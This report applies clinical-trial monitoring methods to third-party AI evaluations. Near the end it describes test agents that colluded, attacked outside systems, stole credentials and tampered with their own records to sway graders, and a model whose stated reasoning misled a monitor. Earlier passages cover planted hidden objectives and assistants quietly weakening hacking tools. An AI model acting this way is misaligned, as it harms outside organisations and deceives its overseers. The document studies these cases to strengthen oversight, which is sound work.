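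The FDA also analyses the data that companies submit. According to the agency, these analyses and its inspections exposed misconduct at Panexcell and at another Indian CRO, Synchron. The FDA told Synchron that investigators had found a notebook there listing 14 of the 16 pairs of subjects with nearly identical curves. Remeasuring stored samples is about as close as a drug regulator can get to rerunning an AI test, and FDA staff did this in another case with 2,392 plasma samples. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* reports that the differences between the two sets of measurements suggested someone at the CRO had altered the volume of plasma it analysed.

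*Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool* (Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma, 2024) reports that no formal test for duplicated curves exists, so deciding whether two curves are too similar remains a matter of judgment. Transcripts are harder to judge, because a model running with little randomness can produce the same text twice without any copying. Identical wording is therefore weak evidence, but transcripts that share a request number, or have the same timings to the millisecond, are almost certainly copies.

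### Key risk indicators and tolerance limits

Looking for every possible oddity takes time, so sponsors also track a few key risk indicators during a study and look more closely at a site when one moves out of range. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring*, for example, flagged centres that reported serious adverse events at less than half the median rate. A low rate could mean that patients are healthy or that staff aren't reporting adverse events.

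A quality tolerance limit applies to the whole trial. For example, a sponsor might decide in advance to investigate if more than 5% of all patients lack a measurement of the main outcome, even if no single hospital looks unusual.

In an AI evaluation, the sponsor can compare testers the way clinical trial monitors compare hospitals. If the work is fully automated, the sponsor can compare machines, days or batches instead. The thresholds below are starting points that a pilot would help improve.

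| Indicator | Look closer when | Possible fault | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | One tester's rate is twice the median | Safeguards are on when they should be off | The tester's tasks sound more harmful |
| Tool errors | More than 2% of attempts fail because of the set-up | A program is missing or the connection drops | The model calls a working tool incorrectly |
| Run length | Median length is less than half that of other testers | Attempts stop early, or someone invented them | A faster server |
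| Variance between repeats | Repeated attempts always agree, or disagree twice as often as elsewhere | Copied attempts or an unstable set-up | A different randomness setting |
| Regrading disagreement | More than 5% of grades change, or nearly all changes go one way | The grader is too strict or too lenient | A few ambiguous tasks |

Variance between repeats is the least familiar of these. Suppose the model succeeds three times in four at each of 60 tasks and always fails at the other 190, for an overall success rate of 18%. A tester who attempts every task twice should get one success and one failure on about 22 of them. If the two results match on all 250 tasks, the sponsor should ask whether the second attempts took place.

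For the evaluation as a whole, the sponsor could set a tolerance limit of 20 attempts (1%) lost to broken tools or missing logs. That is half the 40 successes separating the reported 18% from the threshold. The sponsor has to choose the limit before it knows the result, so it should plan for a result close to the threshold.

### What TEMPER found

*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether monitors who follow such indicators visit the right hospitals. The study, known as TEMPER, covered three large cancer trials whose staff used warning signs, or "triggers", to decide which sites to visit. The triggers included late forms, slow answers to queries and treatment that broke the trial's rules. The researchers paired each of 42 triggered sites with one that had few warnings but a similar number of patients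 and a similar length of time in the trial. Monitors visited both sites in each pair, usually within four weeks of each other.

The monitors found at least one new serious problem at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.365).

More than 70% of the problems concerned consent, and most of those involved re-consent, such as delays in asking patients to sign again after an update on side effects. Before the first analysis, a review committee had recommended a second comparison that left out the re-consent problems. In that comparison, 86% of triggered sites had serious problems, against 60% of the others, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The triggers therefore seem to have had some value, but monitors who visited only the triggered sites would have missed serious problems at more than half of the others.

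The main comparison was also unlikely to show that the triggers worked. The researchers had expected serious problems at about 70% of triggered sites and 40% of the others. But 81% of the untriggered sites had a serious problem, so even perfect triggers could have produced a gap of at most 19 percentage points. The definition of a serious problem may have been too broad to distinguish a bad site from an ordinary one.

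Only three triggers had even a modest link with what monitors found: slow answers to queries, breaches of the trial's rules, and a "general concern" among staff. High recruitment had no clear value, even though it would have flagged Kirkman-Campbell at once, which is a good reason not to choose indicators based on famous frauds.

An AI sponsor should use indicators to decide what to read first, and still read a random sample of everything else. It can record how often flagged and unflagged batches have faults, and drop any indicator that doesn't help predict faults. It should also let an engineer who is uneasy about a batch have it checked without citing a number. These checks are quicker than in medicine, because reading a few unflagged transcripts takes hours, while visiting an extra hospital can take days.

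### A tester with 60 successes

In the running example, four testers each attempt all 250 tasks twice, making 500 attempts per tester. They succeed 60, 100, 100 and 100 times, which adds up to the reported 360.

If the testers did equivalent work, each should have about 90 successes. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves such a count, is

√(500 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 8.6

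The first tester had 30 fewer successes than the average of 90, a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would put at least one of four testers that far from the average about once in 500 evaluations. Comparing with the average slightly understates the gap, because the first tester's low count also pulls the average down. Compared with the other three testers, the shortfall is about 4 standard deviations.

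Without the first tester, the rate is 300 out of 1,500, or exactly 20%, and the developer has to add the extra safeguards. A reader who saw only the total could not tell that the decision depended on one person's work.

The calculation assumes that all four testers used the same model, tools and time limits, and that one attempt did not affect another. It also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is false but makes the result more conservative. If the model could solve only 60 tasks, as in the earlier illustration, the standard deviation would be about 4.7, and the first tester would be more than 6 standard deviations low.

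Every tester had every task, so hard tasks can't explain the low count. Hospitals can't make such a clean comparison because each treats different patients, and *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* notes that these differences may explain apparent differences between sites. From the start, the evaluator should therefore share out the attempts so that every tester gets every task, instead of giving each a separate set.

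The tester may still have done nothing wrong. Perhaps a slow server made attempts run out of time, the tester received an older version of the model, or a program was missing from one machine. The tester may also be right and the other three wrong. For example, their machines might have kept files from earlier attempts, letting the model find the answers. The sponsor needs to find out what happened before it excludes anyone's results.

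A task-by-task comparison would help explain the shortfall of 40. If it comes from 20 tasks that the other testers solved both times and this one never solved, those tasks probably have something in common, such as a tool that was not installed. If the shortfall is spread over many tasks, the more likely cause is a short time limit or a strict grader.

Three testers with exactly 100 successes each would deserve a question too. Chance would produce a three-way tie only once in several hundred evaluations.

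The sponsor should also be careful about how many comparisons it makes. With five indicators and four testers, it makes 20 comparisons, each of which could raise a false alarm. If it investigates every result more than two standard deviations from the average, it should expect about one false alarm per evaluation even when nothing is wrong.

Four testers are also fewer than the minimum of five trial sites that De Viron and colleagues recommend for their method. They warn that it may miss a fault that affects more than 20% of the data, and one tester in four is already 25%. If all four used the same poor prompt, their results would agree but all be too low.

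### Samples with a known answer

Medical laboratories can catch a shared fault by analysing samples whose contents someone else knows, which is called proficiency testing. In the United States, most laboratories that run the more complex tests on patients must take part. For many tests, an outside organisation sends five samples three times a year and compares the laboratory's answers with the correct ones. Staff must handle these samples the same way they handle patients' samples, and a laboratory that sends them to another laboratory can lose its licence.

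Checking laboratories with prepared samples is less reliable when staff know which samples are tests, as they usually do. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, avoided this problem by sending prepared urine samples through methadone clinics, so that 13 laboratories took them for patients' samples. The laboratories did badly, missing between 11% and 94% of the samples that contained barbiturates and between 0% and 100% of those that contained cocaine, depending on the laboratory. The researchers concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know to be tests.

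The simplest equivalent in AI is to test the grader. The sponsor can mix transcripts of known successes into a batch without identifying them. If the grader accepts all 29 planted successes, the sponsor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, the miss rate that would hide a true rate of 20%. A grader that missed one in ten would have a just under 5% chance of accepting all 29 (0.9²⁹). This works only if the planted successes are as hard to recognise as real ones. A batch of planted failures would show whether the grader accepts everything.

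A sponsor can also test the whole evaluation by sending the same model twice under different names. With 2,000 attempts each time, the two success rates should rarely differ by more than about 2.4 percentage points. The test can also reveal bias if the names suggest that one copy is about to be released and the other is an old research model, since the evaluator then has a reason to go easier on the first. A developer that benefits from leniency has little reason to run this test, so a regulator or another outside body should do it.

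Having a second evaluator run the same tasks is a more expensive check, but it also gives the sponsor a spare set of results. If one evaluator reports a success rate of 18% and the other 24%, and the extra successes are genuine, the higher figure is usually the better guide to what the model can do. Agreement between the evaluators is less informative if both used the same prompts and software.

### Finding a planted behaviour

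To test whether an evaluator can find misbehaviour, someone has to supply a model that misbehaves in a known way. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described these flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model learned to add chocolate even where it didn't belong, and it also exploited some flaws that the researchers had described but never trained it to exploit.

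Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and analysing its internal workings. The team that failed could only send prompts and read the answers.

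With only four teams, the exercise can't show how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had good reason to keep looking. An evaluator on a normal commission might stop after a day of finding nothing. A harmless-looking planted model, sent under an ordinary codename, would be a fairer test of routine work.

Finding one planted behaviour is weak evidence of an evaluator's general ability. Even if an evaluator found ten out of ten, the sponsor could be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about a quarter of similar behaviours. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones, since researchers have to know how to create them.

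Evaluators' contracts should include consent to blind tests, without saying when the tests will come. An outside party could keep a sealed description of each planted behaviour so that the sponsor can't change it afterwards. The sponsor has to reveal the test before the evaluator publishes, or the public may read an alarming report about a model that nobody uses.

### When the assistant is an AI model

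Evaluators increasingly use AI models to write software, read transcripts and grade attempts. If a model does this work poorly, even an honest and skilled evaluator can report a wrong result.

Even an accidental fault can be costly. The flaw behind the theft of METR's credits, for instance, was in an AI-written application.

An assistant might also do worse work on some subjects than on others, perhaps because its training discourages it from building hacking tools. An evaluator can work around an open refusal, but weak code delivered without a warning looks like any other code until someone tests it.

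In the running example, an assistant might build the tools the tested model uses to attack its targets. Slightly worse tools could easily mean 40 fewer successes out of 2,000. That might explain the 60 if only one tester used the assistant, but if all four did, comparing their results would not reveal the problem.

An evaluator can check for this problem by giving the assistant the same programming job twice, once with its real purpose and once with a neutral description. It can also have another developer's model build the same tool and compare the two versions. Neutral descriptions won't work for grading, because the transcript of a hacking test reveals what the work is for. The evaluator should instead plant transcripts with known answers, and repeat this whenever it changes to a new version of the grading model.

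## What to do when a check finds a problem

Clinical researchers call any departure from a study's plan or rules a deviation. Most are trivial, such as a blood test a day late, and the site simply records them. A deviation is important if it could significantly affect a participant's rights or safety, or the reliability of the results. Sponsors handle important deviations in much the same way everywhere. Suppose a clinic's refrigerator fails over a weekend, and nine participants then receive doses from the warmed stock:

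1. Classify the deviation. This one is important, because the heat may have spoiled the drug.
2. Protect people. The clinic stops using the stock, and doctors contact the nine participants before anyone argues about whose fault it was.
3. Preserve the records. Staff set aside the remaining vials and copy the temperature log before newer readings overwrite it.
4. Find the cause. The refrigerator did send an alarm, but to a nurse who had left the clinic in March.
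5. Take corrective and preventive action. Replacing the drug corrects the fault. Sending alarms to two current employees, and updating the list whenever someone leaves, deals with the cause. A few months later, the sponsor tests whether an alarm reaches them.
6. Audit for cause. Routine audits follow a schedule, while an audit for cause goes where the trouble is. The auditors might check whether the nurse's other duties also lapsed.
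7. Report a serious breach. European Union law gives the sponsor at most seven days after it learns of a breach that is likely to significantly affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data.
8. Decide whether to use the data. Statisticians analyse the trial with and without the nine participants.

The steps overlap in practice. The seven days usually run out before anyone knows the cause, so the first report to the authority is often incomplete.

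### What Cetero's chemists falsified

The last step is much harder when nobody can tell which records are false. Cetero Research, a CRO, had a laboratory in Houston that measured drugs in volunteers' blood, mostly for bioequivalence studies. Each run, or batch, included control samples. If their readings were wrong, the chemists had to abandon the run, document the failure and recalibrate the machine. But Cetero paid its chemists by the number of runs they completed, and some doubled or tripled their income, according to *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation in Scientific American.

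In April 2009 Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the machines, told Cetero in a letter sent through a lawyer that many chemists were falsifying data. He had photographs showing that operators had switched control samples between runs. In June he called the FDA but missed a meeting with its agent. Two days later Cetero told the agency about the allegations and said that it had hired an outside auditor. Cetero Research (2011) correctly described this as reporting itself, but it did so about two months after Briscoe's letter.

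FDA inspectors arrived in May 2010 and returned in December. In July 2011 the agency gave three reasons for distrusting the laboratory, reprinted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies*. Chemists had widely falsified the dates and times at which they extracted samples. They had apparently manipulated "prep" runs, done before the official ones, so that the results would meet the acceptance criteria. They had also documented the prep runs so poorly that Cetero could not determine the extent of the problem. In one study, inspectors found prep runs before 35 of the 36 runs of volunteers' samples.

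Cetero blamed the false dates on chemists who wanted extra pay for weekends and holidays. The FDA replied that this did not explain the false weekday records, according to MedCity News. Cetero's former lawyer said that only six people had committed fraud, that the company had fired them all, and that nobody had shown any result to be wrong. He may have been right, but without the missing records nobody could separate the good results from the bad.

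### How the FDA sorted the studies

The FDA at first questioned everything the laboratory had analysed between April 2005 and June 2010. In April 2012, after talks with Cetero, it divided the studies into three groups, which an FDA notice sets out:

| When Cetero did the work | What the FDA required |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2005 to 29 February 2008 | Reanalyse the stored samples if they had stayed stable; otherwise repeat the study |
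| 1 March 2008 to 31 August 2009 | Have an independent auditor check all of Cetero's part of the study |
| 1 September 2009 to 15 June 2010 | Nothing further |

For the middle group, the auditors had to follow the FDA's plan for examining the electronic raw data. Sponsors had to submit every audit report in full, so they could not commission several audits and submit only the most favorable one. One weakness was that a sponsor could use the auditor Cetero had already hired.

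The FDA's treatment of the last group is harder to defend. It chose 1 September 2009 because Cetero ordered staff in writing that day to stop one kind of misconduct. But FDA inspectors had listed undocumented preliminary runs in two studies that Cetero analysed between September and November 2009. The order was weak evidence that staff had stopped, and the FDA could at least have required audits of a sample of the later studies.

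The FDA has been stricter in other cases. When it lost confidence in MDS Pharma, an earlier contractor, it told companies that it preferred them to repeat the studies, and that its second choice was reanalysis at a different laboratory. In 2025 it rejected every in vitro study (a laboratory test outside the body) by Raptim, another contractor.

About 100 drugs on the American market had relied at least partly on Cetero's tests, and 81 of them were generics. The FDA pulled none of them while it waited for new data, and it refused to name them. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said the risk to patients was "quite low" and that repeating studies exposes volunteers to some risk too. By spring 2013 the agency had received submissions for 53 drugs and reviewed 21, and it had found no problems. Some companies missed their deadlines. In August 2011 the FDA had asked Watson Laboratories for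 new data on a painkiller, preferably within six months. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval in August 2020, after Watson had repeatedly failed to send any data, according to the agency's *Watson Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of an Abbreviated New Drug Application* (2020).

European regulators identified 12 affected medicines and asked what evidence would remain for each without Cetero's work. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Medicines studied at Cetero Research facility*, the agency recommended suspending seven generics because their approval required a bioequivalence study and they no longer had a reliable one. It kept the cancer drug Temodal on the market because studies done elsewhere confirmed the results, and the antibiotic Tygacil because Cetero's data did not support any of its approved uses.

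The European approach transfers well to AI evaluation. A sponsor can exclude the suspect transcripts and check whether the remaining ones still support the decision. It should also tell everyone who relied on the original result. An oncologist who had treated patients in the Temodal study learned about Cetero from a reporter, and the drug's American label still showed the doubtful data in 2013.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

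In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The first duty in such a case is to people outside the study, who never agreed to take part.

On 8 July OpenAI began a test of its own, launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared internal system, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR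 does not know why. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and later published its own report.

Anthropic then searched its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday it notified Irregular, which had built the test environments, and the three organisations affected, though it could not immediately reach one of them. Anthropic published its account on Thursday 30 July.

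Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open internet connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. The incidents therefore went undetected for up to three months. Once Anthropic looked, disclosure took a week, which is about as fast as European law requires of a trial sponsor, and Anthropic also told the public. It did less well at warning the victims, which it delayed over a weekend. Claude had extracted login credentials in one incident, and a company whose credentials have leaked would want to know immediately.

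Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although a contractor had built the environments. Under Good Clinical Practice, a sponsor likewise remains responsible for work it contracts out. Taking responsibility in this way also avoids weeks of argument over who misunderstood whom.

### Looking for the cause

Anthropic revised its first explanation of the incidents after about a month. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. On 31 August it added that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and in September it published the evidence. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model usually kept attacking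 and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Publishing in July was still right, but a sponsor should label an early explanation as provisional. If Anthropic had kept to its first account, closing the internet connection might have looked like a complete fix. That would not be enough, because in a separate incident reported on 4 August, UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

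Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, so preparing for the outside audit was itself useful. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found nothing else of similar severity.

METR's investigation at OpenAI came closest to an audit for cause. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, up from a planned two. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. After the team raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

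Six days is still very little for an incident of this size. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The data also left out a small part of the relevant activity. Worse, the agents under investigation had tampered with their own records because they expected the grader to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. Clinical monitors worry about doctors altering charts, but they don't have to worry about tampering by the disease being studied.

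METR mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise. METR also said it knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

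The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's precautions failed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the behaviour to particular training runs, if possible, and test whether the planned fixes address the cause. This could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic is more suitable for this kind of investigation. It runs for eight weeks at first, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

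### Repairing the fault and testing the repair

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company did in the month after its disclosure. As an immediate correction, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also built a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

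To prevent a recurrence, Anthropic set conditions for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.
- Have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible one is more likely to look outside the permitted area.
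- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop any that goes out of bounds.

The fourth condition requires no extra resources and addresses a specific fault in the original tests. An instruction not to use a connection still makes sense if someone leaves it open by mistake, but a claim that the connection does not exist would then be false.

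Companies often write such lists of changes after an accident, and clinical sponsors are supposed to check later whether the changes worked. Anthropic did part of this check by running its monitors on the old incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a different set, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without this test, Anthropic might have relied on the transcript monitors to catch the incident that worried it most.

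The underlying behaviour is less common in newer models but has not gone away. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could not identify a single cause in Mythos 5's training.

### What to rerun in the example

In the running example, one tester had 60 successes in 500 attempts, while the other three had 100 each. The developer should first postpone the release or add the extra safeguards provisionally. It should also keep the exact version of the model, since the evaluator can't repeat the test without it. The evaluator should copy the tester's machine before anyone repairs it.

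A small rerun may reveal the cause. The evaluator could choose 20 tasks that this tester failed and the other testers solved, then run them on both the suspect machine and a clean one. If the model succeeds only on the clean machine, the suspect machine is probably at fault. The rerun results should not go into the final success rate, because the evaluator chose only tasks that had failed the first time, and replacing those results could only raise the rate.

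Suppose the logs show that, after the tester's first 200 attempts, an update deleted a program the model needed. The model had succeeded 40 times before the update (20%) and 20 times in the 300 attempts after it (about 7%). The evaluator can sort the work by period, as the FDA did with Cetero's. It can keep the first 200 attempts, after reading a sample to make sure the program was working, and rerun all of the other 300, including the 20 successes, because repeating only the failures could raise the model's success rate but not lower it.

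If the rerun produces 60 successes, the total is 300 + 40 + 60 = 400, or exactly 20%, and the extra safeguards become mandatory. One fewer success would leave the developer below the threshold, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. The sponsor therefore needs to decide before the rerun how it will treat a result this close. It could, for example, apply the safeguards to any result of 19% or higher.

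If the logs show no cause, someone else should rerun all 500 attempts on a clean machine. The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of the other testers' work, because the fault might be theirs. In that case, the first tester's 12% would be the most reliable figure.

Until the cause is known, the report should give both the 18% from all 2,000 attempts and the 20% from the 1,500 without the suspect tester. The 18% may include hundreds of attempts made with a broken tool. The 20% leaves out a quarter of the data, and the evaluator would be choosing to exclude it after seeing how that changes the result. Only the 20% reaches the threshold, so an evaluator that published just one figure would in effect be making the developer's decision without saying so.

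Until the rerun is finished, the developer should act on the 20% result. If the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, it can remove them in a few weeks, but it can't undo an attack by someone who used the model without them. The final report should still show the original 60 successes and explain what replaced them.

### Acting on a finding that holds up

A check will often show that the evaluator was right and the problem lies with the model. The sponsor then has to act on a result it may have hoped to overturn.

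*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence that developers do this. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

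The 86% figure probably overstates how often developers failed to act, perhaps by a lot. A company counted as responding only if it announced a particular change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or had already planned to, would count as not responding. Companies sometimes have good reasons to say little about a security flaw, but an outsider cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair. Of the 211 findings the researchers tracked, they documented some use in government policy for 40, and only one case involved binding action.

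After an inspection, the FDA generally expects a written reply to its inspectors' observations within 15 working days. An AI developer could commit to replying to each significant finding within the same period. In its reply, the developer would state whether it accepts the finding, what it will change, who is responsible, and when the change will be made. The evaluator would then test the change. A developer that disagrees with a finding should say what evidence would change its mind. If the details would help an attacker, the developer could send them to the evaluator and publish only that it had replied and whether the change passed the test.

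The nine years that Watson's painkiller stayed approved suggest that there also needs to be a consequence for missing a deadline. The developer could commit in advance to answering every significant finding before it lifts restrictions on a model.

If a rate of 21% is confirmed in the example, the developer should resist the temptation to avoid the safeguards by raising the 20% threshold, even if it has good arguments that 20% was always too cautious. It should apply any new threshold only to the next model, and publish it before anyone has tested that model.

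## Who checks the sponsor and the evaluator from outside

There may be nobody to stop a developer from raising its threshold after a bad result, because its monitors are its employees and its evaluator hopes to be invited back. Drug companies face the same temptation, so in medicine part of the checking is done by people the company does not choose and cannot dismiss.

### Inspectors, registers and outside committees

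The FDA inspects sponsors and CROs as well as clinics. At a clinic, inspectors compare patients' charts with the data the company submitted. At a sponsor, they read the monitoring reports and ask what managers did about them. In a 2007 warning letter, for example, the FDA faulted Aventis for how it had monitored a study of the drug Ketek.

The agency can disqualify a doctor who deliberately or repeatedly breaks the rules, which ends that doctor's access to experimental drugs. Under a 1992 law, it must also bar anyone convicted of a felony connected with a drug's approval from working for drug companies in any role. AI evaluation has no equivalent penalties, so someone who invented transcripts at one evaluator could start a new one the next month.

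Inspectors visit few sites, though. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The figure was rough because the FDA had no complete list of trials. FDA headquarters also downgraded 68% of the cases in which inspectors had recommended the most serious classification. A 2010 report from the same office found that, for drugs approved in fiscal year 2008, the FDA had inspected 1.9% of American trial sites and 0.7% of foreign ones.

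Inspection coverage is higher in trials that decide an approval. In a BMJ investigation of FDA oversight, Demasi (2022) reported that the agency inspected 9 of 153 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial (6%) and 10 of 99 in Moderna's (10%). None of the nine Pfizer sites was among the three that Ventavia ran. If the FDA had drawn nine sites at random, it would have had about a one-in-six chance of including at least one of those three.

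An AI inspectorate could check a much larger share with a small staff, because there is far less to inspect. The outside evaluations that Belfer Center researchers collected come to about 130 a year. Thirteen inspections a year would cover a tenth of them, and the inspectorate could choose evaluations with results close to a threshold.

Trial registration exposes missing results and also makes it harder to change a trial's question afterwards. Leading medical journals have required it since 2005, and American law since 2007. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before 2000, when registration was rare, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those decades,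 but the drop is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their main outcome late.

A register needs enforcement too. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of the 4,209 trials required by US law to report results within a year did so, and that the government had not fined anyone for missing the deadline. An AI register could record the model, the number of tasks and the threshold before the model first attempts them. If a developer later raised its threshold from 20% to 25%, the change would be public.

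Independent data monitoring committees act while a study is still running. In December 2006, the committee for a 15,000-patient trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib saw that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer abandoned the drug that weekend, after spending about $800 million on it. Pfizer's own team had not seen the comparison, so it could not dismiss the deaths before the committee acted. An outside group could do similar work during a long AI training run if the developer agreed in advance to show it safety results as they arrived.

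### What laws and pledges require in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to testing the models themselves. They may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators, developers could end up using the second exception most of the time. Meta declined to sign the Code. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act since 2 August 2026.

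California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's approach, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

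California has since passed two laws about the evaluators themselves. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to implement both laws faster.

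Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. Such a requirement would take further legislation, which Newsom's administration recommended in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to shut down a model in an emergency.

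The only federal measure is a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

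According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the later date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor did not start until June.

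The accord also sets no standard for auditors' qualifications or independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but the gap is real. Under the accord, a firm that had helped design a developer's safeguards could also judge them.

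| Law or pledge | What it requires of outside evaluation | Status | Who oversees the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions | Voluntary; fines possible under the AI Act since August 2026 | Nobody yet; the AI Office is working on criteria |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of how developers use outside evaluators | In force | Nobody |
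| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designation and registration of auditors; no duty to hire one | Signed 9 September 2026; registry due by 2029 | The state of California |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure similar to SB 53 | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator, hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | Nobody |

So in most of these arrangements, the evaluator answers only to the developer that chose it. No body enforces AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

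### Proposals for overseeing evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can establish. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but an auditor at level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company.

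The levels would stop a developer from calling both a week of prompting and a four-month stay an "audit". METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why assigning a level may be hard. METR had staff interviews and internal training data, which sounds like level 2, but it studied only one question and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

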